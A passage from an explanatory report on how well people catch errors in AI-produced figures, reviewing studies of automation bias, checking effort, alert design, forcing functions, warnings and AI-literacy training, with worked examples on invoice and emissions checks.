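Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. They may have become less careful or faster with practice. The first three tables may also have taken longer to read. The software didn't record the order in which each worker saw the tables, so Beck and colleagues couldn't test whether accuracy fell as workers completed more tables.

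The time workers spent on a screen was a poor sign of whether their check had worked. They averaged 54 seconds when the AI's value was wrong and 55 when it was right. They averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. In the control-room experiment by Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, students who caught the aid's error had spent longer on the conflicting readings.

Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy either. But when Beck and colleagues divided workers into four groups by time and adjusted for other differences, the slower workers were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong values, but also rejected more correct ones. The two results could differ because a few people left the task open while doing something else, since extreme times distort a simple correlation more than a comparison of groups.

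Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Workers with less favourable views accepted fewer wrong values but rejected more right ones, and were more accurate overall. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views. These later recruits may be more like the people a company would normally hire online, since Beck and colleagues had selected the survey group to represent American adults.

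Sceptical workers may be better at spotting errors, or they may just be more willing to click "Incorrect". That willingness helped in this experiment because most of the scored values were wrong. Suppose scepticism makes someone five percentage points more likely to reject any value, right or wrong. Their accuracy in this experiment would rise by 0.7 points. Among 1,000 figures with 20 errors, they would catch one more error but reject 49 more correct figures, so their accuracy would fall by almost five points. A company that chose sceptical checkers might therefore get more false alarms than it expected.

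### When rejecting a figure takes more work

Half of the workers had to type the right value whenever they rejected one, while accepting a value took only a click. These workers rejected fewer values, both wrong and right, so undercorrection rose and overcorrection fell. The two changes had opposite effects on accuracy, which was slightly higher overall for the workers who had to type, at 68% compared with 66%.

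That small advantage in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between workers, but the reductions in rejections and overcorrection remained. Their abstract in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (April 2026) mentions that workers made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. It leaves out the fall in overcorrection and the accuracy figures, which come from the 2025 preprint, so someone who read only the abstract might think that typing had made workers less accurate overall.

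The extra uncorrected errors fit the view that people weigh effort against benefit, since a worker unsure about a value can avoid typing by accepting it. But the typing came after the check, and a worker who had already found the mismatch only had to copy a number from the table. The data don't show whether workers skipped the comparison because they expected more work, or made the comparison and accepted a value they doubted.

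Overcorrection may have fallen for a more encouraging reason. Someone about to reject 533 has to find the right number to type, and may discover that it is 533. If so, having to type a correction helped people notice their own mistakes, as well as discouraging them from reporting the AI's.

One design can be better than the other even though they are equally accurate. If a wrong total costs a company $100 and a needless rejection takes up one minute of a colleague's time, the company should prefer the design that results in fewer missed errors, even if it also results in many more rejections. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another supply corrections. Rejecting a value would then take the first group no longer than accepting it.

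### Bonuses and first impressions

The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, undercorrection or overcorrection. It was small, and a worker of average ability had at best about a one-in-ten chance of getting it, so its expected value was at most about 7.5 pence over ten tables, or less than a penny per table. The larger bonus in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance, so the emissions result doesn't rule out an effect of money. A bonus also can't help someone who doesn't know how market-based emissions work, and Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers were already trying hard and were limited by the task itself.

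The AI's early record made no difference either, unlike in the Berlin simulator experiments. Workers who had seen three wrong values performed about as well on the other seven tables as those who had seen three right ones.

First impressions of the AI had little chance to last in the emissions experiment. Workers who started with three right values then saw four wrong ones among the next seven, so anyone who was checking would soon have learned that the AI made mistakes. Workers who missed the early errors had no reason to become more careful. Beck and colleagues also suggest that workers may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change, or may have judged each value separately. If workers were already comparing almost every value with its table, an early error couldn't have made them check much more.

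The conditions encouraged checking, which was the whole task. The table was on the same screen as the question, and workers had no deadline or other work to get back to. Between 40% and 70% of each worker's ten values were wrong, and the task took about nine minutes after the instructions. A clerk who has to find each invoice during a busy afternoon would probably complete fewer checks, so the 82% detection rate for altered digits is likely higher than it would be in office work. Beck and colleagues also had no group that extracted the values without seeing an AI suggestion, so it's unclear how many mistakes came from seeing the AI's number and how many people would have made on their own.

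### What people can consult

People's ability to find errors also depends on what they have to check against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gave 162 online workers answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. Some answers contained figures, such as a percentage fall in the number of nests lost to predators, but most were text. On average, 30% were wrong. The workers saw one of three kinds of supporting information:

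- the full article as a PDF, which they could search
- the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a keyword search
- an explanation written by an AI model.

Accuracy and approval rates can be used to estimate how many errors each group caught. Approvals include the wrong answers that people missed, while accuracy includes the wrong answers that they caught. With *e* as the share of answers that are wrong, the detection rate is

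*d* = ½ + (accuracy − approval rate) ÷ 2*e*.

The approval rates were 71.5% with the full article, 64.7% with the retrieved paragraphs and 86.5% with the AI explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these averages.

| Supporting information | Time per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | About 74% | About 9% |
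| Retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | About 40% | About 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who saw the AI explanation were significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either of the other groups. They were just as confident in their judgements as the other groups. They also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group.

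Suppose these rates applied to 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong. Checking with the full article would take almost 13 hours and catch about 15 errors. Checking with the AI explanation would take about 7 hours and catch 8. This would save around 50 minutes for each additional error missed, and more if someone has to recheck every rejected answer. People using the explanation would judge 97% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for those using the full article, but more than twice as many errors would reach the final data.

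The explanation may have done badly because of how Irons and colleagues produced it. They told workers that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was right or wrong. In fact, they had asked the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. Workers who believed the instructions had a good reason to trust the explanation. A model asked to find mistakes might have helped them more.

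The retrieved paragraphs were a better compromise, but they can miss errors in figures because the search looked for text that resembled the AI's answer. If the AI has taken a number from the wrong part of a report, the search may return that passage and leave out the one with the right number, so the clerk would see a perfect match.

The type of support made no clear difference to the accuracy of short answers, such as the location of a study. Accuracy did differ for lists and summaries, where people had to combine information from several places. Copying an invoice total is more like giving a short answer. Deciding whether an emissions figure covers the whole company may be more like writing a list or summary, because the relevant sentence could be many pages from the table.

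Irons and colleagues left out articles for which workers hadn't opened enough of the supporting information or had finished in less than 30 seconds. They replaced workers who had two or more of their three articles left out. The detection rates therefore apply to people who at least opened the evidence, and would be lower across a whole workforce if some people never opened it.

### People who look and people who don't

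In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about online videos and recorded which parts each person played. They then compared people who looked at the source video with people who didn't. Some participants had an AI assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

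In that round, people who hadn't played the part of the video with the answer were right only about 20% of the time. Those who had played more than half of that part did almost as well as people without an AI, with accuracy 9.4 percentage points lower for short videos and 5.1 points lower for long ones. Participants' average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 whether they had a helpful AI, a deceptive one or none.

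For long videos, participants gave 60% of their third-round answers without watching the relevant part. Overall accuracy was about 44%, compared with about 81% among those who watched it. Most of the wrong answers therefore seem to have come from not watching. In the emissions tables, by contrast, many people probably missed the rule errors while looking at the number.

However, Møller and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to watch the video, and those who did may have been more careful in general. Some may never have asked the AI, in which case they weren't checking its answer. The questions also required facts from a video rather than a comparison between two figures, so the gap may be different for a clerk checking a figure against an invoice.

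### Checks that are done but not independent

Looking at the source may help less if someone has already told the checker what to expect. Hospitals try to prevent this by asking the second nurse to check a dose independently, without hearing the details from the first. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney that had this rule for most drugs. Of 3,563 doses that required a double-check, nurses checked only 36, or 1%, independently. For 92.5%, one nurse "primed" the other by sharing at least one of the details to be checked. The other 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

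These double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time but had no clear benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. These errors included departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the results were compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in the odds of an error to a rise of about a fifth. There were too few independent checks to tell whether they would have worked better.

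When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses may have chosen well, asking for help when they were unsure. But the checks were not randomly assigned, so the checked doses may have differed from the others in other ways.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes observations and interviews in children's wards and attributes priming partly to a lack of time and staff. The researchers called the primed checks "performative at best". Some nurses also thought a full check was unnecessary for a familiar patient and drug. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is a reasonable guess about the prescription, but that day's syringe could still contain the wrong amount.

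The prompts in the emissions experiment primed workers in the same way, by giving them the AI's number to look for. To check the number independently, they would have had to read the value from the table before seeing the AI's answer. Requiring this would be a kind of cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes people think before they accept an answer.

A more recent trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals suggests that independent double-checks can help some nurses. In simulated drug rounds with planted errors, nurses caught 66.3% of errors when one nurse checked alone and 77.7% when two checked independently. The improvement came from nurses with at least five years' experience, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Less experienced nurses did no better in pairs. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers, which suggests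 that they made less effort when they knew someone else would check after them.

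## Whether interface design can get the check done

Software designers can decide what a clerk has to do before she confirms a figure. They can make the check harder to skip, quicker to do or more likely to reveal an error, though few designs do all three. Clerks have to respond to a pop-up that blocks the screen, but they can do so without looking at the invoice. A link to the invoice makes the check quicker only for clerks who click on it.

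### Alerts that interrupt and alerts that don't

An interrupting alert blocks the user's work until they respond. It can stop people from overlooking a check, but it doesn't make the check quicker or give them more reason to do it.

Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, spent 12 months tracking an alert that reminded staff at seven cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking. One version popped up when staff opened a patient's record and came back ten minutes later if they postponed it. The other appeared in a general section of the record and didn't interrupt them. Staff marked the screening as done in 2,817 of the 5,121 visits with an alert, and about 85% of those responses came through the pop-up.

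This seems to favour interrupting people, but staff probably saw the pop-up first on most visits. Some who responded to it might have responded to the quieter reminder if they had seen only that. Chen and colleagues didn't randomly assign visits to one version or the other, so the 85% doesn't show how many screenings the pop-up added.

A response didn't always mean the task was finished, either. Staff said they had done the screening in 55% of visits, but the records contained the patient's answers in only 32%. So in at least 1,170 visits, someone clicked to say the screening was complete when the patient's answers weren't in the record. Some staff may have asked the questions without writing down the answers. A dialog for AI-produced figures could have the same problem if people click "Correct" without opening the source.

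The pop-up also took up time when staff postponed it. It appeared 2.7 times for every completed screening, and 12.7 times at one clinic. Staff who postponed it spent an average of 52 seconds per visit doing so, almost as long as the 53 seconds it took to complete.

A hospital in Seoul, apparently the one whose emergency department Yoo and colleagues studied, took the opposite approach and shows drug alerts as a line of text that doctors can ignore. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) analysed 2.7 million of these alerts, shown to 993 doctors over 18 months. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, towards the lower end of the 49% to 94% range the paper cites from earlier studies.

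The Seoul result shows that quiet alerts don't necessarily fail, but not that they work better than pop-ups. Cha and colleagues had no comparison group, and other hospitals' alerts may have been less useful. The way they counted overrides may also have made the alerts look more effective. The alert appears while the doctor is still typing and disappears once the prescription meets the recommendation, so a doctor who was going to enter an acceptable dose anyway could count as having followed an alert they never read.

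### Fewer prompts and changing prompts

Designers can also remove prompts that are unlikely to catch an error. Users then have fewer checks to do, and each one is more likely to be worth the time. Seeing fewer prompts also gives users less chance to form a habit of dismissing them without checking.

The smoking alerts show how readily people ignore misdirected prompts. Three doctors judged which kinds of visit should normally include smoking screening, and 696 of the alerts had appeared during other visits. Staff said they had completed the screening in 63% of the suitable visits but only about 3% of the unsuitable ones. Removing the unsuitable alerts would have raised the overall completion rate from 55% to 63% without screening any more patients. A company that cuts its prompts should therefore count the errors people catch, because the completion rate can rise without any more checking.

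Suppose an AI system gets 20 of 1,000 invoice totals wrong, and the software picks out 200 totals that include 16 of the errors. It might choose totals from faint scans or from invoices whose line items don't add up. If the clerk checks all 200 and finds 80% of the errors in them, she catches about 13. Checking a random half of all 1,000, as in the earlier example, would take 500 checks and catch 8. But nobody would check the other 800 totals, which contain 4 errors. If the software chose no better than chance, the 200 totals would contain about 4 errors, and she would catch about 3.

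Changing a prompt's appearance addresses habituation directly and requires no extra work from the user. In the Android app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, students still rejected risky apps less often over time, but the decline was slower when the prompt's appearance changed. Such changes would do little for a clerk who skips checks because she trusts the system or has no time. Repeatedly moving the buttons could also annoy someone who confirms hundreds of figures a day.

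### Required typing and forced delays

Some hospitals try to stop doctors from ordering a drug or test for the wrong patient by making them type something or wait before they can continue. Researchers can't easily count these mistakes, so many use a measure called retract-and-reorder. It counts cases in which someone places an order, quickly cancels it and places it again for a different patient, so it misses errors that nobody notices.

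Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, used the measure in a randomised trial. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group of staff saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open, and a third had no extra step. Both the click and the typing reduced errors. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) compares the trial's 41% reduction with a 35% fall in near misses during its own eight-week project, which also required retyping.

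A forced delay had a similar effect. Doctors in five New York emergency departments had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity, and wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to a summary of the study by the medical publisher NEJM.

Each confirmation took only a few seconds, but wrong-patient orders were so rare that doctors spent 1.5 hours confirming orders for each error they avoided (54 minutes and 0.6 errors per 1,000 orders). At the clerk's rate of $60 an hour, avoiding one error would cost $90, only slightly less than the $100 cost of a wrong invoice total in the earlier example.

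These steps work well for slips. A doctor knows which patient she means to treat, so a pause lets her notice that she has the wrong record open. A clerk usually doesn't know what an invoice total should be, and she won't find out by waiting 2.5 seconds or by copying the AI's figure from the prompt into a box. Requiring her to type the figure from the invoice would make her open it, but that takes much longer than typing someone's initials.

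People may also learn to type the initials as automatically as they once clicked "OK". *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that, in the eight-week project, retyping added an average of 6.2 seconds to each ordering session, but only 4.0 seconds for staff who knew the system better. The times alone don't show whether these staff had become quicker at a useful check or had stopped thinking about it.

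Some people bypass a required step altogether. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence behind American safety guidance for electronic health records. The guidance used to recommend letting staff open only one patient's record at a time. A randomised trial and several other studies found that this didn't reduce wrong-patient errors. Some staff got around the limit by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally, which created new risks. The latest guidance drops the recommendation.

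### The user's answer before the AI's

An interface can also ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. This prevents the AI's answer from anchoring the user's, and it makes complacency harder because the user has nothing to accept yet.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases, with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A simulated AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating in the last case contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgement. The others gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating.

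| Accuracy in the case the AI got wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People judged much more accurately before seeing the AI's wrong rating, but the advantage had largely gone by the time they confirmed or changed their judgment. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before seeing the rating and only 32 afterward, so at least 17 gave up a correct answer.

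Few participants simply accepted the AI's mistake, 10 of those who judged first and 15 of the others. More chose "medium", which Agudo and colleagues counted as wrong. By subtraction, these were 32 of the people who judged first and 35 of the others. They seem to have compromised between the AI and the witnesses.

A second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Participants' own judgements were again more accurate when they gave them first, by about ten points on a 100-point scale. But when they confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right about all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

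The effect might be better for figures than for witness statements, which leave more room for doubt. A clerk who reads 533 in a table and then sees 553 in the prompt can't settle on something in between, and she can find out which is right by looking at the table again. Still, the experiments suggest that software shouldn't just ask for a first answer and then let the user abandon it with one click.

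Agudo and colleagues propose using the AI as a second opinion and having someone else examine any disagreement. For invoices, a clerk could type each total from the document, and the software could compare it with the AI's. If the clerk gets 1% of totals wrong and the AI 2%, and they rarely make the same mistake, the software would flag about 30 totals in 1,000. But the AI would no longer save the clerk time. In the earlier example, typing a total takes 60 seconds, compared with 48 for checking one.

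The extra time matters more under a deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), the experiment with imaginary aliens that Haduong and Smith cite, compared showing people AI advice before they made their own decision with showing it afterward. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster and, in general, just as accurate. Overreliance rose slightly under time pressure among people who answered first, so answering first didn't fully protect them from following bad advice. This suggests that a busy office should ask for an independent answer only where it is likely to catch serious mistakes.

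### Questions that make the user think

Asking for a first answer is one kind of cognitive forcing function. Others hide the AI's answer for a time or ask people to question it. In the 2021 study that is the usual starting point for this research, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who gave their own answer first did better when the AI was wrong than people who saw its answer immediately, although neither group fully avoided automation bias.

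Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They did particularly badly with participants who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems, and these may be the people who most need encouragement to check.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about an AI's plan for a writing task. The 214 participants saw five plans and the drafts the AI had produced from them. Three plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group had to answer a quiz question about what a step in the plan assumed. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group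 just clicked "Proceed".

According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but its advantage was statistically significant only over the question about failure. People who answered the assumptions question weren't significantly better at catching errors than people who clicked "Proceed". When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as in the control group. This doesn't directly contradict the result on overreliance, because the accuracy measure includes false alarms as well as missed errors, but it does make the assumptions question hard to recommend.

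People's preferences don't seem to be a good guide to what works. Participants found the two questions together the most helpful, although the combination had no clear benefit. Ghosh and colleagues report that people in Buçinca and colleagues' study often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that asks staff which dialog they like might choose one that catches fewer errors.

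People may also put up with a demanding question once but give it little thought the hundredth time. Most experiments are too short to show whether this happens.

| Design | Period covered | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| In-line drug alerts | 18 months | Overrides rose after the first year |
| Smoking-screening alerts | 12 months | Completion rate stayed stable |
| Delay before confirming a patient's identity | 4 months | 30% fewer wrong-patient orders; this is a short-term result |
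| Typing a patient's details | 8 weeks | 35% fewer near misses overall |
| Warnings that change appearance | 3 weeks | Students rejected fewer risky apps, but the decline was slower |
| Own judgement before the AI's | One session | Not tested |
| Questions about an AI's plan | About one hour | Not tested |

The two studies of hospital alerts ran long enough to show whether people's responses changed over a year. Completion of the smoking screening didn't fall, so a prompt doesn't always lose its effect. But clinics got help from tobacco specialists and had monthly meetings about the alerts, which may have kept staff interested. In Seoul, doctors' override rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. Doctors who received more alerts had larger increases, which fits alert fatigue. The number of alerts also rose after the first year, so more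 of them may have been unhelpful.

### Evidence next to the figure

Designers can make checking easier by putting the evidence where people are already looking. This helps when people skip checks because the source takes too long to find. Hospitals have tried showing a photograph of the patient in the electronic record, so that doctors may notice they have opened the wrong patient's record without having to click or type anything.

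*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders for about 72,000 patients. Wrong-patient orders were significantly less common when a photograph was shown, and showing it took no extra staff time. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 40% lower for hospitalized children whose records had a photograph. Neither study randomly chose which patients had photographs. Hospitals may be less likely to photograph patients who arrive in an emergency, when staff are also more likely to make mistakes. Rzewnicki and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, staff and circumstances, but may have missed some.

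For an AI-produced figure, the picture in the dialog could be the relevant part of the table, shown beside the AI's value so that a clerk could compare the two without opening another file. The row and column headings would need to be visible, because without them a value from the wrong year would look like a match. The clerk would still have to look, and reading headings takes more effort than recognising a face.

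Software can also let users look at the evidence before they see the AI's answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for food scientists, answering questions using a database of foods, chemicals and diseases. Six people with experience in food science tried it, and some found problems by tracing an answer back to the evidence. With so few users and no comparison group, the study can't show whether they caught more errors than they would have with an ordinary chatbot.

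Evidence on the screen is only useful if it includes what the user needs. Lee and colleagues describe a test of an earlier interface in which someone asked why spinach is good for gout. The system found gout in its database but failed to look up spinach. The only visible sign was that spinach was missing from a table of search terms, which a user could easily overlook. In the later study, people couldn't detect missing information unless they already knew it. The clerk would have the same problem if the dialog showed one page of an invoice and a discount appeared on the next.

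### Explanations that help locate an error

Some AI-produced figures are calculated, so people can't check them against a single line of a document. An explanation can help if it lets people check each step separately and if, as the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, following it is much easier than solving the whole problem.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of presenting solutions to school maths problems. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The solution converts the width and length to 5 and 10 feet, then multiplies them to get 50. An error in any step can make the final number wrong.

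Each of the 125 students in the analysis saw ten solutions in one format. The ordinary format was a block of text. The interactive formats showed the steps as highlighted text, as lines of simple code or as a diagram with arrows between the numbers. They also put the question beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour. Students had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

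| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The figures for finding the wrong step are the most useful. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who clicked "Incorrect" every time would have judged 90% correctly, more than any group managed. Guessing which step contained the error would have been much harder. The diagram's 19-point advantage over ordinary text is therefore good evidence that it helped people understand what had gone wrong.

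The evidence on speed is weaker. No two formats differed statistically significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test result for accuracy, for finding the wrong step and for time, which looks like a copying error. They didn't set a time limit, and they gave each student only one correct solution, so they could learn little about overcorrection. Someone who expects errors in nine of ten solutions will also search much harder than someone who expects them in one of fifty.

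A similar diagram could help an accountant check a company's total emissions if the AI had added up figures from several sites. She could see whether a site was missing or whether the AI had added kilograms to tonnes. For a number copied from a table, the diagram would have only one step, so showing the table would be simpler.

### A redesigned confirmation

A user can answer the prompt "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533. Confirm?" without looking at the company's report. The following redesign, an untested illustration, requires her to use the report.

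The new dialog opens the emissions table, hides the AI's value, and displays the question "Which cell gives the company's Scope 3 emissions for 2020?" The user selects a cell or clicks "Not in this table". If the user selects a cell, the software compares the number in it with the AI's value. If they match, the software accepts the figure. If they differ, it shows both numbers and prompts the user to look again.

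| What the AI got wrong | What the user selects | Does the dialog expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| It gave 553 when the table has 533 | The cell with 533 | Yes |
| It used the value for 2019 | The cell for 2020 | Yes, if she reads the column heading |
| It used the Scope 2 value | The Scope 3 cell | Yes, if she reads the row heading |
| It used a value that covers only the company's European sites | The same cell as the AI | No |

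The European figure passes because the user and the AI make the same mistake. If a footnote says that the row leaves out the company's other sites, she has to read it and know that the figure should cover the whole company. Selecting a cell doesn't test whether she knows this. A match might even make her more confident in a figure she would otherwise have questioned. The dialog could also include a question about which sites the figure covers, but that would add a step, and she might still misunderstand the rule.

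To catch numbers from the wrong cell, the prompt must hide the AI's value. If it displayed 533, a busy user could search for 533 and click wherever it appeared, even in the wrong year's column. Hospitals have the same problem with barcodes on patients' wristbands. Weatherford and colleagues report that scanning them reduces errors, but staff can scan a copy of the wristband away from the bed. The software then records a match, although nobody has confirmed who is in the bed.

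In the earlier example with 10 altered digits, 5 values from the wrong cell and 5 breaches of the reporting rules, a worker who did every check would catch about 14 of the 20 errors. If the new dialog raised detection to 95% for the altered digits and wrong cells but made no difference to the rule breaches, she would catch about 16. But if she had been clicking through half of the old prompts without looking, she would have caught only about 7 before, so most of the improvement would come from getting her to do the checks she used to skip.

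If finding and selecting a cell takes 50 seconds, checking 1,000 figures takes almost 14 hours. Checking half of them the old way, at 48 seconds each, takes less than 7. The dialog could open the report at the right table. If that cut each check to 20 seconds, all 1,000 would take under 6 hours. The software shouldn't highlight the cell the AI used, though, because the user might then check the digits and ignore the headings.

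If every report had the same layout, people might still turn the new step into a routine, clicking the same place each time without reading the headings. But when the layout changed, a careless click would often produce a mismatch, whereas a careless click on "Correct" looks the same as a careful one. The company could also check whether people were still reading the headings by comparing their selections with an expert's on a small sample of tables.

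Careful users would sometimes select the wrong cell too. If that happened for 3% of the figures the AI got right, the dialog would produce about 29 false alarms in every 1,000 figures, roughly twice the number of real errors it exposed. Users might then learn to assume that a mismatch was their own mistake and accept the AI's number. Participants in Agudo and colleagues' study often gave up correct judgements in a similar situation. The dialog could guard against this by requiring the user to select the cell again before accepting the AI's value, or by sending the figure to a colleague who hasn't seen either answer.

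## Whether warnings, training and pay increase checking

A company can also leave the dialog as it is and warn the clerk that the AI makes mistakes, teach her how the system works, or pay her for accuracy. A warning should help if she skips checks because she overestimates the system, but it should help less if she clicks by reflex or knows about the errors and has no time to look for them.

Researchers at Boston University tested warnings on students working under time pressure, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (2026). They told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify ChatGPT's output on that task. The warning about maths had no significant effect, and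 checking stayed low.

Some students said they already trusted AI to do maths. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, a co-author, wrote that the message was "overridden by competing pressures and trust in certain tasks". But if both tasks had the same time limit, lack of time alone wouldn't explain why only one warning worked, unless the maths took longer to check.

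Scientific American doesn't give the number of students, the length of the time limit or the share who checked. The maths warning may have had no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The article also doesn't mention a group without a time limit, so the evidence that the deadline reduced checking is what the students said.

Checking an invoice total partly resembles both tasks. The total is a number, so the clerk may trust a computer with it, as some students did. But she checks it as she would check a summary, by opening a document rather than redoing a calculation. A warning that the system can misread invoices might work better on her than a warning that AI is bad at maths.

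### General warnings and specific ones

The most common warning is a line saying that the AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes that such general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to use, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial it covers, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change whether medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

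Specific warnings look more promising. In another study in the review, people were better at identifying an AI's errors in three kinds of task when they were told where it tended to fail. A clerk who reads "This system sometimes reads the subtotal as the total" knows what to check, which she wouldn't learn from "AI can make mistakes". The Boston result suggests that even a specific warning can fail if people don't believe it or have no time to act on it.

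In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that an advance warning lowered general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on people's reasoning. A simple disclaimer had no effect.

The review also describes an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people got advice from a language model on logic problems and on estimating numbers from images. The researchers tried showing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high, and giving advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but people generally didn't get better at telling good advice from bad. Someone checking figures would therefore miss fewer errors but also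 flag more correct figures as wrong.

In a preregistered experiment in Germany, 1,417 people said which AI answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. The researchers varied whether an answer carried a disclaimer, which sources it cited, its topic and whether it was true. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose an answer to verify. People were more likely to choose answers they already doubted, and less likely to choose those that cited a highly credible source.

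The German experiment measured intentions, and it used political claims, which are very different from invoice totals. Still, it points to a problem with putting a source link beside each figure, because a busy clerk may take the link itself as a sign that the figure is correct and never click on it.

### What a lesson can change

Short warnings may fail because they don't explain enough. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a longer explanation on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read a text about how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, how it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

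The students then worked on eight maths puzzles written for roughly 13- to 15-year-olds, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. For each puzzle, students either accepted ChatGPT's solution or chose from four other answers. They had no time limit. Overall, they accepted the wrong solutions 52.1% of the time.

The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

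| | General introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| All solutions accepted | 68.4% | 55.9% |
| Right decisions about whether to accept | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The lesson made students reject more of ChatGPT's solutions, but most of the increase was in rejections of correct ones. That increase was statistically significant, while the fall in accepted wrong solutions was not. If the same changes applied to 1,000 invoice totals with 20 errors, a clerk would catch one or two more errors and reject about 174 more correct totals. In practice she would probably do better, because she could check doubtful totals against the invoices.

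Students who rejected a wrong solution often hadn't found the mistake. They then chose the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), when guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The lesson didn't make students think longer, as both groups took about a minute and a half per puzzle.

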